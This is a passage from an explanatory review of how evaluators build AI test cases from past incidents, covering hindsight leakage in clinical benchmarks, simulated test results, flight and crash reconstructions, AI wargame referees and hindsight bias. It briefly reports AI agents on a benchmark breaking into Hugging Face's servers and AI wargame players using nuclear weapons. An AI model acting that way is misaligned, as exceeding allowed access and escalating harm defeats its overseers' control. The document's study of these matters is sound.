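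The instruction that the drafting agent must preserve "factual tensions" would do particular harm in a decision case. The examples given are signals that people did not act on and safeguards that did not prevent the outcome. An evaluator who reused these contexts to test decisions would be giving the AI a list of the alarms that turned out to matter, which a shift supervisor at a chemical plant would not have.

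*Before the Action* states that its process does not recover "the exact historical information state". It uses "conclusion-free" to mean only that a context meets the paper's rules on what to withhold.

They also had experts check 20 cases from each of three fields, and 92 percent of the 60 passed on every criterion. The rate was 80 percent in biomedical science, 95 percent in social science and 100 percent in financial analysis. The sample had no safety cases, so it gives little evidence about the 103 that matter most here. The experts judged whether the context was informative and open to several hypotheses, whether the reference hypothesis was complete, and whether the evidence supported it. They did not check the dates of facts. Every sampled case passed on openness, which is the closest of these criteria to a leak test because a text that gives away its answer should suggest only one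 explanation.

### HindAudit: measuring what the text gives away

HypoArena's auditor looks for stated causes and causal wording. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) used hospital records to measure whether that kind of filter is enough. They call their audit HindAudit.

In the examined benchmarks, a model reads a short description of a patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. The builders usually take the description from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis, most often the discharge summary. If the model orders a test that the patient never had, a *simulator*, usually another language model, makes up a result. Hindsight can therefore come from three sources: the final diagnosis, when the simulator has it; the rest of the patient's file, which the simulator also reads; and the case text that the tested model reads.

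Zhu and colleagues assembled 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database from one US hospital centre, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses. To study the case text, they prepared several versions of the same admission:

- The *presentation-time record* has the patient's sex, the triage notes (main complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), allergies, and past and family history.
- The *benchmark-style summary* is a description that a language model wrote from the hospital record, following the published instructions of an existing benchmark. The researchers kept it only if it passed that benchmark's filter for naming the diagnosis.
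- The *discharge history* is the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four small open models read one version at a time and ranked the 50 groups. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top choice was correct.

| Reader | Sex and complaint only | Presentation-time record | Benchmark-style summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models, 1,053 patients | 25.2 | 25.4 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
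| The same, diagnosis terms deleted | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
| Replication, 1,091 other patients | 23.5 | 25.0 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Simple text classifier | 35.0 | 33.1 | 48.1 | 55.1 |
| Six agents that could order tests | not tested | 30.7 | 37.9 | 43.2 |

The same models appeared to perform more than 50% better when they read the summary instead of the record available when the patients presented, although the patients and their illnesses were identical.

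Deleting diagnosis terms did not narrow the gap between scores on the summaries and scores on the presentation-time records. The filter had rejected about a third of the summaries for naming the diagnosis, but 47 percent of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. When the researchers deleted these terms from every version, all the scores fell by three to five points, and the gap was 14.8 points, compared with 14.2 before. For the text classifier, they also deleted words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history. It still scored 14 points higher on the summaries than on the main complaint alone. Much of its success came from descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" (black, tarry stools), which points to bleeding in the gut.

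Masking can make a leak worse. When the researchers replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder instead of deleting them, the classifier's accuracy on the summaries rose from 49.1 to 52.5 percent, probably because the number and position of the placeholders revealed the diagnosis. Evaluators who black out key words in an accident report will probably see a similar effect.

Models may also have done better with the summary because prose is easier for them to read than a list of triage entries. To test this, the researchers had the same model rewrite the presentation-time record as a narrative under the same instructions. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, and the summary still led by 13.2. The wording of the question had a larger effect, which makes the size of the gap less certain than its direction. With a different prompt, one model's gap shrank from 14.9 points to 10.0 for the summary and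 from 20.7 to 7.1 for the discharge history.

The researchers found the gap while exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. They therefore wrote down a rule that both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least five points wide, then repeated the comparison on 1,091 patients whose records no language model had yet read for the study. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Because these patients came from the same hospital data, the result is stronger evidence against a fluke of the sample than against a peculiarity of the hospital. The models were also small enough for the researchers to run on their own server without sending out patient records. The size of the gap for the strongest current models is still unknown.

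An audit can miss a leak if it compares the average probability that classifiers give to the correct diagnosis. One of the failed tests made this comparison between a classifier that read summaries and one that read complaints, and found almost no difference. Yet the summary classifier was right 13.4 points more often. Its average probability was no higher because it was less confident in its answers.

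### Why the gap is an upper bound

Some of the 14 points may reflect information in the summaries that a physician could legitimately have had at the time, rather than hindsight. MIMIC-IV doesn't include the note an emergency physician writes on first seeing a patient, so the presentation-time record lacks the patient's own account of the illness, which a physician would normally ask for.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman. The record from her arrival lists weakness as the complaint, with a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of arthritis. The summary written after her stay mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for her knee. It doesn't name intestinal bleeding, but any doctor reading it would think of it. A reader can't tell from the summary whether she mentioned the stools to the first person who asked, in which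 case they belong in the information set, or whether somebody picked them out of a long conversation because the diagnosis had made them important.

The gap therefore includes both hindsight and ordinary history-taking, in unknown proportions, so it is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. That limit is approximate, because the past history in the presentation-time record also came from the discharge summary and may contain some hindsight. Only notes written at admission could separate hindsight from ordinary history-taking.

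The pattern across diagnoses fits either reading. The summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or a procedure. It raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction, the condition in Zwaan and Singh's emergency-room example, and lowered it by nine for nausea and vomiting, where the complaint is practically the diagnosis. A patient with an obstruction could have told a doctor that she had stopped passing gas, but a writer who knew about the obstruction would also be more likely to include that detail.

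### The simulators, and the ranking that barely moved

Benchmark builders had worried more about the simulators, since it seems reckless to give the final diagnosis to a model that is inventing test results. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained *judges*, which are statistical models that guess the diagnosis from laboratory results, on real results only. If a simulator was leaking, its results should point to the diagnosis more strongly than real ones do. They measured this as

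retention = (*p*<sub>sim</sub> − 0.02) / (*p*<sub>real</sub> − 0.02),

where *p* is the average probability that the judge gives to the true diagnosis, from simulated or real results, and 0.02 is chance with 50 groups. A value of 1 means that simulated results are as informative as real ones, and a leak should push it higher.

The simulated signal was never stronger than the real one. Simulators trained on hospital data kept 70 to 84 percent of the real signal, while general models working from a prompt kept 16 to 62 percent, depending on the model and the judge. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's input raised the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. None of the five registered tests of the simulators found the leakage they were designed to find. The rest of the patient's file had a small effect on the results that was consistent across simulators.

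These negative results are limited because the agent in the main test hardly used laboratory results. It scored 20.7 percent with real results and 19.6 percent with none, so a leak would have made little difference. A follow-up test used a stronger agent on 175 cases in which laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis. The agent's accuracy was four percentage points higher when the simulator had the full file than when the simulator knew only the patient's sex and complaint. One plausible cause is that the simulator made patients look more like textbook cases. With the full file, it turned 61 percent of unexpectedly normal results abnormal, compared with 39 percent without the file. This was an exploratory finding in a small group, and the study didn't cover scans or pathology reports, where a simulator has more room to hint at the diagnosis.

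The six agents in the last row of the table got real test results, so only the case text differed. All six scored higher on the benchmark-style summaries, but only one of the 15 possible pairs swapped places. A leaky text may therefore be good enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which of several models is better, provided the models differ clearly in strength. The two that swapped were already close, and the study did not test whether leaky cases can separate models of similar strength. The higher scores are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to estimate how often a model would be right at the bedside.

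### How the choice of facts gives the answer away

As with the black stools, a case about Flight 1549 can use only facts available at the time and still give away the outcome. The NTSB credits the survival of everyone on board partly to the aircraft's slide/rafts, which this flight did not have to carry, and partly to rescuers close to the river. The crew could have known about the rafts and the boat traffic on the Hudson before take-off, so both pass the date test. But a case that mentions them and omits the length of LaGuardia's runway 13 steers the model toward the river. If the captain had tried for LaGuardia and hit a building, the report would presumably have focused on the altitude, the wind and the rooftops under the approach, and a case drawn from it would be slanted by those details instead.

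No case can include everything in *I*(*t*), so the writer has to choose which facts to include. If that choice depends on how the event ended, the chosen facts together carry information about the ending, even though each one was knowable at the time. Checking facts one at a time can't detect this, and neither can searching for forbidden words, which is why deleting the diagnosis had so little effect.

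An evaluator can copy HindAudit's comparison. One group of readers gets the finished case, another gets only material from before the decision point, and both guess what happened. If the first group does much better, either the finished case contains hints about what happened or the earlier material is missing something, and the evaluator has to find out which. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information recorded at the time or, if that isn't possible, reporting a score on such information next to every benchmark score.

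Cutting every suspicious detail also creates a problem, because it can leave the model with less information than the decision-maker had. An emergency physician can ask about the patient's stools, and Sullenberger could ask the controller about Teterboro. If a model gets only the triage record, its mistakes may come from missing information.

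## When the model asks or does what the people involved did not

The obvious way to supply missing information is to let the model ask for it. In a *static* case, the model reads one text and gives one answer. In an *interactive* case, it can ask questions, order tests or take actions, and see the results before continuing. This is closer to how people work in clinics and cockpits. It can also show whether the model can identify which facts it needs, whereas in a static case somebody has already selected them.

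The record of an incident contains only the answers to questions people asked and the results of actions they took. In Zwaan and Singh's emergency-room example, the physician put off the CT scan until a constipation medicine had failed, so the file has no scan from the first day. A model could reasonably order one on arrival, but nobody knows what it would have shown. The evaluator has to refuse the request, invent a result, or use the next day's scan, by which time the obstruction may have got worse.

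Actions are harder to handle than requests for information. A blood test barely changes the patient's condition, so the evaluator can often give the model the recorded result even if it asks a little earlier than the doctors did. An action changes what happens next, so the rest of the record describes a different course of events. If a model has a four in five chance at each step of choosing what the people in the record chose, the chance that it is still following the recorded events after five steps is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three.

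### Choosing which facts to ask for

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to ask for information. Ling split each medical case into short facts and showed the model only the patient's initial presentation. The model then made one request at a time, in its own words. A program compared the wording of each request with the facts of the case and released at most one. After each request, Ling made a fresh call to the model for a diagnosis based on the information released so far.

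For comparison, the same model read all the facts in the case, without the diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful. A fresh call then made a diagnosis from the top of that list. Ling calls the step-by-step condition *foresight* and the ranked list *hindsight*. The model had diagnosed all 181 cases correctly when it saw everything at once, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain much of what follows.

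After three requests, the model was right in 33.1 percent of cases. It was right in 73.5 percent when given a hindsight list of the three facts it had picked after seeing the whole case. Part of the gap arose because three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. When Ling shortened the hindsight list to match the number of facts the requests had produced in each case, accuracy fell to 63.0 percent, still about 30 points higher than with the requests. Accuracy rose slowly with more requests, reaching 52.5 percent after twelve, compared with 77.3 percent for the hindsight list.

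These figures come from one model, which is GPT-5.5 according to the paper's main text but DeepSeek V3.2 according to its appendix. Ling repeated the comparison with four models on 59 of the cases. All four did worse when they had to ask, although for one the difference could have been due to chance.

Better questions would not necessarily close the whole 40-point gap, because the model picks the tests on the hindsight list after seeing their results, which no doctor can do. If one blood value in the file is wildly abnormal, the model can put that test first. A doctor has to choose tests without knowing the results, and many sensible choices will turn up nothing useful. Ling acknowledges this, calling the hindsight list a reference and not evidence that the whole gap is avoidable.

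Some of the gap does come from poor requests, though. A quarter of the model's requests produced a fact it already had. When Ling added the top fact from the hindsight list to cases the model had misdiagnosed, the model corrected itself 38.8 percentage points more often than when Ling added another unseen fact from the same case. On a separate set of 200 cases, a better procedure for requesting facts raised accuracy by 14.5 points.

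Another 16 percent of the requests matched nothing. A request can fail because the doctors never ran the test, or because the matching program didn't connect the model's wording with the fact on file. Ling tried to rule out both explanations by replacing free requests with a menu of 103 things to ask about. On the 120 cases compared, the model reached 31.7 percent with or without the menu, while the hindsight list reached 75.0 percent. This is fairly good evidence that wording wasn't the problem. But every case had the same menu, so the model could still choose a test that the patient never had.

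A model loses a turn when it asks for something the doctors did not, whether the idea was foolish or better than anything they thought of. Because it has only a few turns, it scores best by asking what the doctors asked. The test therefore works against an evaluator who wants to find out whether a model would have caught something the doctors missed.

### SDBench and the invented test result

Returning nothing also gives a hint. If the file of a solved case has no kidney biopsy, the doctors presumably solved it without one, and a model can use that to look elsewhere. Replying "normal" hides the gap and is often correct, since many tests come back normal, but it is false for a test that would have revealed the disease early.

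When someone orders a test that the original case file doesn't mention, SDBench supplies an invented result that fits the rest of the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes how 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* were made interactive for this benchmark. The doctor or model being tested starts with a short summary and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. Tests have prices, so ordering everything is expensive. A second language model, the *gatekeeper*, has the full case file, including the final diagnosis. It releases a finding only in response to a specific request, and it also writes the invented results.

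Physicians diagnosed about 20 percent of the cases correctly, while Microsoft's best-known system, running on OpenAI's 2025 model o3, diagnosed about 80 percent correctly. The physicians could not consult colleagues or reference books, a considerable handicap on cases that a journal published because they were hard.

Inventing results for unrecorded tests keeps the interaction going without penalising an unusual question. It also means that two doctors who order different unrecorded tests are in effect examining slightly different patients. Because the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, a result invented to "fit the case" will fit the diagnosis, whereas real patients often have misleading test results. Zhu and colleagues' simulators revealed little overall, though one with the full file made patients look more like textbook examples. An evaluator can reduce these problems by logging which findings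 came from the file and which the gatekeeper invented, then checking how many correct diagnoses depended on an invented finding.

### Turning back to LaGuardia

An evaluator can invent a plausible blood count, but inventing the result of a turn towards an airport would decide the outcome of the whole case. For Flight 1549, the investigators could instead use a flight simulator, which can calculate where an aircraft without engine power will come down.

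According to the NTSB's report, the pilots in these trials knew what was going to happen. They started just before the loss of thrust and tried to reach a runway. The investigators discarded five of the 20 runs because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the remaining 15, the pilot turned immediately and landed safely. Five of the seven attempts on LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded, as did two of six on runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro.

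The investigators then added a delay for the crew's reaction. One pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13 and did not reach it. A single run is weak evidence of how long a crew could wait and still reach the runway. But waiting almost certainly makes it harder, because an aircraft without thrust continuously loses height or speed.

Even if the captain had turned back at once, the odds in the simulator were not much better than even, and a failed approach to LaGuardia would have ended among buildings. The eight simulator landings alone therefore don't show that he should have gone back. The simulator results help estimate the chance that turning back would have worked, but they can't determine how to grade the decision.

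The trials also don't quite test the decision a model would face. The decision point of 1528:05 came 55 seconds after the captain said "birds", and by then the aircraft had turned and descended. An evaluator would need new runs that start from the aircraft's actual position, height and speed at that moment to find out what would have happened if the captain had accepted runway 13.

A language model that reads the case and thinks for as long as it likes has the same advantage as a pilot who knows that the birds are coming. In an interactive version, the evaluator can make each question use up simulated time. If asking the controller about Teterboro takes ten seconds, the next message should show the aircraft ten seconds further along. Otherwise the model can collect information indefinitely while the aircraft stays at the same point over the Bronx.

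### Driving through old crashes

Researchers who test automated cars have taken this method furthest. In a 2021 study, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, the company that runs driverless taxis, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then simulated each crash with Waymo's driving software in place of one of the people involved. They did this twice for some crashes, once for the road user who started the conflict and once for the one who had to respond, which gave 91 simulations.

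In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the road user who had started the conflict, no crash occurred. This is weaker evidence of judgment than it seems, because if the original driver was drunk or ran a red light, replacing him with software that obeys the law removes the danger before the software has anything to decide. The other 39 simulations are more informative because someone else started the conflict. The software avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the result did not change.

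The sample contained only fatal crashes, so the software could only match the people in the record or do better. It could not include situations that people drove through safely but in which the software would crash. Similarly, accident reports never show a needless stop, because they cover only cases that ended in an accident.

The study also lacked a good human comparison. The people in the record had crashed, so doing better than them doesn't show that the software drives better than an alert person. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues published a follow-up that modeled a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. On a set of the Chandler crashes, the modeled driver avoided 62.5 percent and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Any driver who was paying attention would therefore have provided much of the benefit. Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel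 for researchers to compare their actual crash rates with those of human drivers, so the company relies less on reconstructions than it did in 2021.

Regulators have adopted the idea of a standard human. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which authorities can use to decide whether a person could have prevented a given crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) checked these models against real drivers in 38 near-crashes from a US study that had put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. In each, a slower car moved abruptly into the volunteer's lane, and the volunteer braked in time.

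Olleja and colleagues worked out the other car's path from the video and put each model in the volunteer's place.

| Compared with the human driver | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked, no crash | 4 | 0 |

The threshold model detects a car once the car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 1.15 seconds to react and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at the current closing speed. The fuzzy model responds in proportion to the danger and can begin braking gently much sooner. Both models can only brake, so the sample leaves out drivers who escaped by steering.

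The choice of model would matter to a manufacturer. If an automated car crashed in one of the three situations where the threshold model did, a regulator who relied on that model would class the crash as unpreventable, although an ordinary volunteer had avoided one in the same situation. The fuzzy model would set a standard that most of these volunteers failed to meet. Early braking also has drawbacks, such as surprising a driver behind, that a simulation of two cars doesn't include.

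Because the volunteers had avoided all 38 crashes, the models could not beat them on that measure. The Chandler study has the opposite bias, since its human drivers had all crashed. An evaluator would need both kinds of event, and some ordinary driving, to judge whether a human or an artificial driver was safer overall.

This works because a car's movements follow from its speed, its brakes and the road. The simulation is less reliable for the other driver, because it normally repeats what that person did in the original event. If the automated car slows down earlier, the person cutting in might notice and change course. Assuming they would not is tolerable over two or three seconds, since few people can perceive a change and react that quickly.

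### When the other side can choose

In a political crisis, the other side has days to react, and the evaluator mostly wants to know how it would react. The evaluator can't use an equation to work out how Khrushchev would have responded if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites in Cuba in 1962.

One solution is to ask the model for a single decision and stop. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a fictional contest between two nations over a resource called oranium. In every round, each side chooses a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). The researchers wrote the first nine rounds themselves and let the model decide only the tenth and last. Every model therefore faces the same history, and nobody has to work out how the opponent would respond. However, the test can only show whether a model launches in round ten, not whether its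 own choices in earlier rounds would have prevented the crisis.

The alternative is to have a person or another model play the opponent. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluates an AI system in that role in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, and notes that AI has received far less attention as an adversary than as an adviser.

Such an opponent's behavior can depend heavily on its instructions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found a way out. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear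 weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game may explain escalation better than any general tendency of the models. They contrast this with *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which points to training data full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation is right from three versions and a few runs of each. Their players also wrote their own moves, while players in an earlier study, where nuclear use was nearly universal, chose from a menu.

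Uncertainty about what would have happened next is a problem for reconstructed incidents. Suppose an evaluator lets the Petrov case continue after the tested model confirms the attack, with a second model acting as the Soviet leadership. One line in the second model's instructions could decide whether the scenario ends in nuclear war, and the tested model would get the blame or the credit. No record from 1983 can show which version of that line is accurate.

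### Who decides what an action achieves

After both sides have chosen their actions, someone has to decide what happened, such as whether a blockade held or a warning reached the right person. In wargames this is the job of the *adjudicator*, or referee. Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warn that when language models fill every role, their text determines both what an actor attempts and what happens in the simulation. Two of the five failures they list, opaque adjudication and escalation through adjudication, concern the referee. For instance, a referee model could rule that a cautious message enraged the opponent, and the player would seem to have started a war.

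Riedl and Matlin conclude that nobody should base planning or crisis response on such games without a safety case that others can audit, but they think the games are useful for stress-testing models that may influence decisions. This use is close to what an incident evaluator wants, provided the evaluator can separate the referee's contribution from the player's.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured part of that contribution. The test used an exercise about a real incident from July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, take actions over six simulated months. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the referee converts them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds.

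Epstein fixed the dice and the players' actions, then varied how much freedom the referee had. Under *rigid* adjudication, a rulebook sets the target. Under *semi-rigid* adjudication, an AI judge may adjust the rulebook's target, and under *free* adjudication it sets the target alone. The judges were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 378 actions from nine games, running the same judge again changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 percent under free adjudication.

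At those rates, the chance that a second run changes at least one ruling grows with the length of the case. If each ruling had an independent 15 percent chance of changing, at least one of six would change about 62 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the figure is about 26 percent. Epstein's players followed fixed scripts and did not react to the rulings. In a live case, a changed ruling would also alter what the model saw and did next, so two runs could differ much more.

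Totals can hide changes in individual rulings. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook had produced, but the number of successes moved by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. This may not matter to an evaluator who reports an average over hundreds of rulings, but it should matter to one who wants to know how a model handled a particular crisis, since that result may depend on a single ruling. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time Epstein reran a judge.

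None of these figures shows which rulings were right. A rulebook gives the same answer every time, even when its author has misjudged how a government would behave. Historians and former officials can help write the rules for real incidents, but accounts conflict, as the BBC's and Podvig's do on Soviet retaliation.

For a case like Petrov's, it is usually safer to stop at the decision and grade it on the information set. If the evaluator needs the case to continue, perhaps to see whether a model corrects itself after a false confirmation, they can write several plausible replies before running any model. These should include one in which the leadership waits and one in which it launches, with the score reported under each. If the ranking of two models reverses depending on the leadership's response, the evaluator has no basis for saying which handled the crisis better.

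## Hindsight bias in the people and models that prepare cases

Investigators and evaluators usually know how an incident ended, so they are prone to *hindsight bias*, which is overrating how likely or foreseeable an outcome was after learning it. (Outcome bias instead distorts how people rate the decision.) In a 2012 review, the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided hindsight bias into three parts: people misremember what they predicted, see the outcome as inevitable, and think somebody could have foreseen it.

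Foreseeability is the most direct problem for reconstructing incidents, because someone who already knows the answer tends to think the decision-maker could easily have found it.

### What happens when people learn the ending

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted in 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short descriptions of real events that they were unlikely to know. One was a war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage contained reasons to expect either side to win. The students gave a probability for each of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group got only the passage. Each of four other groups also got a sentence presenting one of the endings as the actual outcome.

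The students who got only the passage gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Across six such experiments on four events, telling readers an ending raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not the ending was true.

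The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a second group of students, those who believed the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

These results alone don't prove a bias, because an outcome is also evidence. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win the fifth war, that person should give them higher odds of winning. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view of the world.

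Fischhoff therefore gave 80 other students the passages with endings attached and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't known it. The gap in the first experiment was 10.8 points, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The instruction seemed to work for the war in Nepal, where three of the four endings hardly moved the estimates, but Fischhoff could find no reason for this except sampling error. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't known the ending, which is close to what an evaluator does when rebuilding an information set. Those who knew the ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

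Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find it, and concluded that the original replicates poorly. There is little doubt that the bias exists, since researchers have found it in many other settings and Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 articles about it. But an evaluator shouldn't correct for it by always subtracting ten points.

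Fischhoff also studied memory, with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really gave to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

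Petrov's 50-50 estimate comes from an interview he gave thirty years after the alarm turned out to be false. If his memory shifted in the same way, he thought at the time that a real attack was more likely than not. An evaluator who sets *p* at one half would then be using a number that partly reflects the outcome.

### From the report to the finished case

Summarising Roese and Vohs's review, Motavalli and Nestel (2016) write in *Complexity in simulation-based education* that hindsight leads people to settle on one cause or a few and to hold those closest to the outcome responsible. Their own example is a training exercise in which a medical student and a nursing student look after a simulated patient who feels sick and dizzy. His blood pressure drops a little, recovers briefly and then falls fast, but the medical student sends the nursing student for help only when the patient's heart stops.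 Afterwards, everyone agrees that the medical student should have called much earlier. But that would have removed one of the two people treating the patient when the diagnosis was still unclear and he might still have recovered.

When the blood pressure first dropped in this exercise, the students were trying to set up a drip and work out what was wrong, and nobody had raised the question of calling for help. An evaluator turning the exercise into a case could easily put the decision point there and ask whether to call for help. That question would reveal to the model which of the many things going on was about to matter.

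Warnings also look clearer afterwards, as the historian Roberta Wohlstetter wrote in her study of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Fischhoff says in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early papers, that her book strongly influenced his research. The book showed how hindsight had led people to blame the Navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals amid the noise.

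Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, observed a similar change in how doctors read a single document. They gave focus groups of doctors a real case from a collection of English homicide investigations and asked them to discuss the patient's risk and how to manage it. Halfway through, the facilitators told them that the case had ended in suicide, in homicide or without incident, depending on the group.

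None of the endings made the doctors change their preferred plan. But the groups with the homicide ending pointed out passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before, while the groups with the suicide ending said they had been too sensitive to that risk. These are preliminary results from ten participants, so they can't show how common the effect is. But an evaluator who has to cut a long record down to two pages is in much the same position as the doctors, and will probably keep the lines that fit the ending.

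Hindsight also affects experts who rate how hard a case is. *Hindsight bias* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) studied hospital conferences where doctors discuss a difficult case whose diagnosis a pathologist has confirmed. Doctors who know the diagnosis overestimate how likely they would have been to predict it. If such experts label a case "easy", a model that gets it wrong will look worse than it should.

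*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch experiment that sent four emergency cases to 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians and some general practitioners. The researchers randomly varied whether each case came with a good ending, a bad ending or none, and asked how likely a bad outcome was, to measure how much the ending shifted the doctors' estimates.

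| Case | No ending | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 6.6% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain | 14.9% | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| Trauma | 32.1% | 31.5% | 43.5% |
| Chest pain | 49.2% | 38.2% | 62.2% |

A bad ending raised the estimate by 11 to 18 points in three cases. It made no significant difference in the headache case, possibly because the complication is rare and the doctors knew this regardless of which ending they had read. Good endings had a less consistent effect, lowering the chest pain estimate by 11 points but barely changing the trauma estimate.

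Shifts of this size can change which answer an evaluator marks as correct. Suppose a scan would remove the danger in the abdominal case, and the evaluator considers a bad outcome five times as bad as a scan. By the stopping rule, the scan is worthwhile if the chance of a bad outcome is above 20 percent. An evaluator who hadn't seen the ending and agreed with the average doctor would put the chance at 14.9 percent and mark "don't scan" as correct. After reading the bad ending, the same evaluator would put it at 32.4 percent and mark "scan" as correct.

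### Language models that know the ending

Evaluators increasingly use language models to draft cases, and a drafting model such as HypoArena's reads the whole report before it writes. Experiments that disclose an outcome to a model give some idea of whether this causes hindsight bias in models too.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests for each bias. Each test has two versions of a management decision that differ in the element meant to trigger the bias. In its simplest form, the score is the difference between the model's two answers divided by the larger answer, so answers of 60 and 40 percent would score 0.33.

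The average score for hindsight bias was also 0.33, compared with 0.01 for a program that answered at random. Individual models ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. The lowest score belonged to Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that failed to choose an option in a third of all the tests, so its score is weak evidence that it resists the bias. Two models from the same family, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.17 and 0.53, so an evaluator can't assume that a drafting model has little hindsight bias because a related one does.

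Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, studied a task closer to case preparation. They compared models' judgments of patients' clinical timelines with and without later data, and reported shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

The most detailed test of current models found something different. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated the probability of each result under several conditions:

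- **Foresight:** the model reads only the situation.
- **Disclosure with an instruction to ignore:** the model learns that the result happened, and has to set this aside and predict from the situation alone.
- **Disclosure without the instruction:** the model learns the result and gets the same question about what it would have predicted.

If the models behaved like Fischhoff's students, their estimates would be higher when they were told the outcome and asked to ignore it than when they weren't told. Jhang formally tested for this increase in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, and found that the estimates fell in every case. Flash's estimates dropped by 1.9 points at the low setting and 4.0 at the high one. The drop was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Sonnet 5.5, according to the adjusted statistical bounds.

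Leaving out the instruction to ignore the result raised the estimates by 3.9 points in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 points in Flash at its high setting. These were the only such increases that Jhang's tests confirmed. Both were smaller than five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter, and even without the instruction, Flash's estimates were about three points lower than in foresight.

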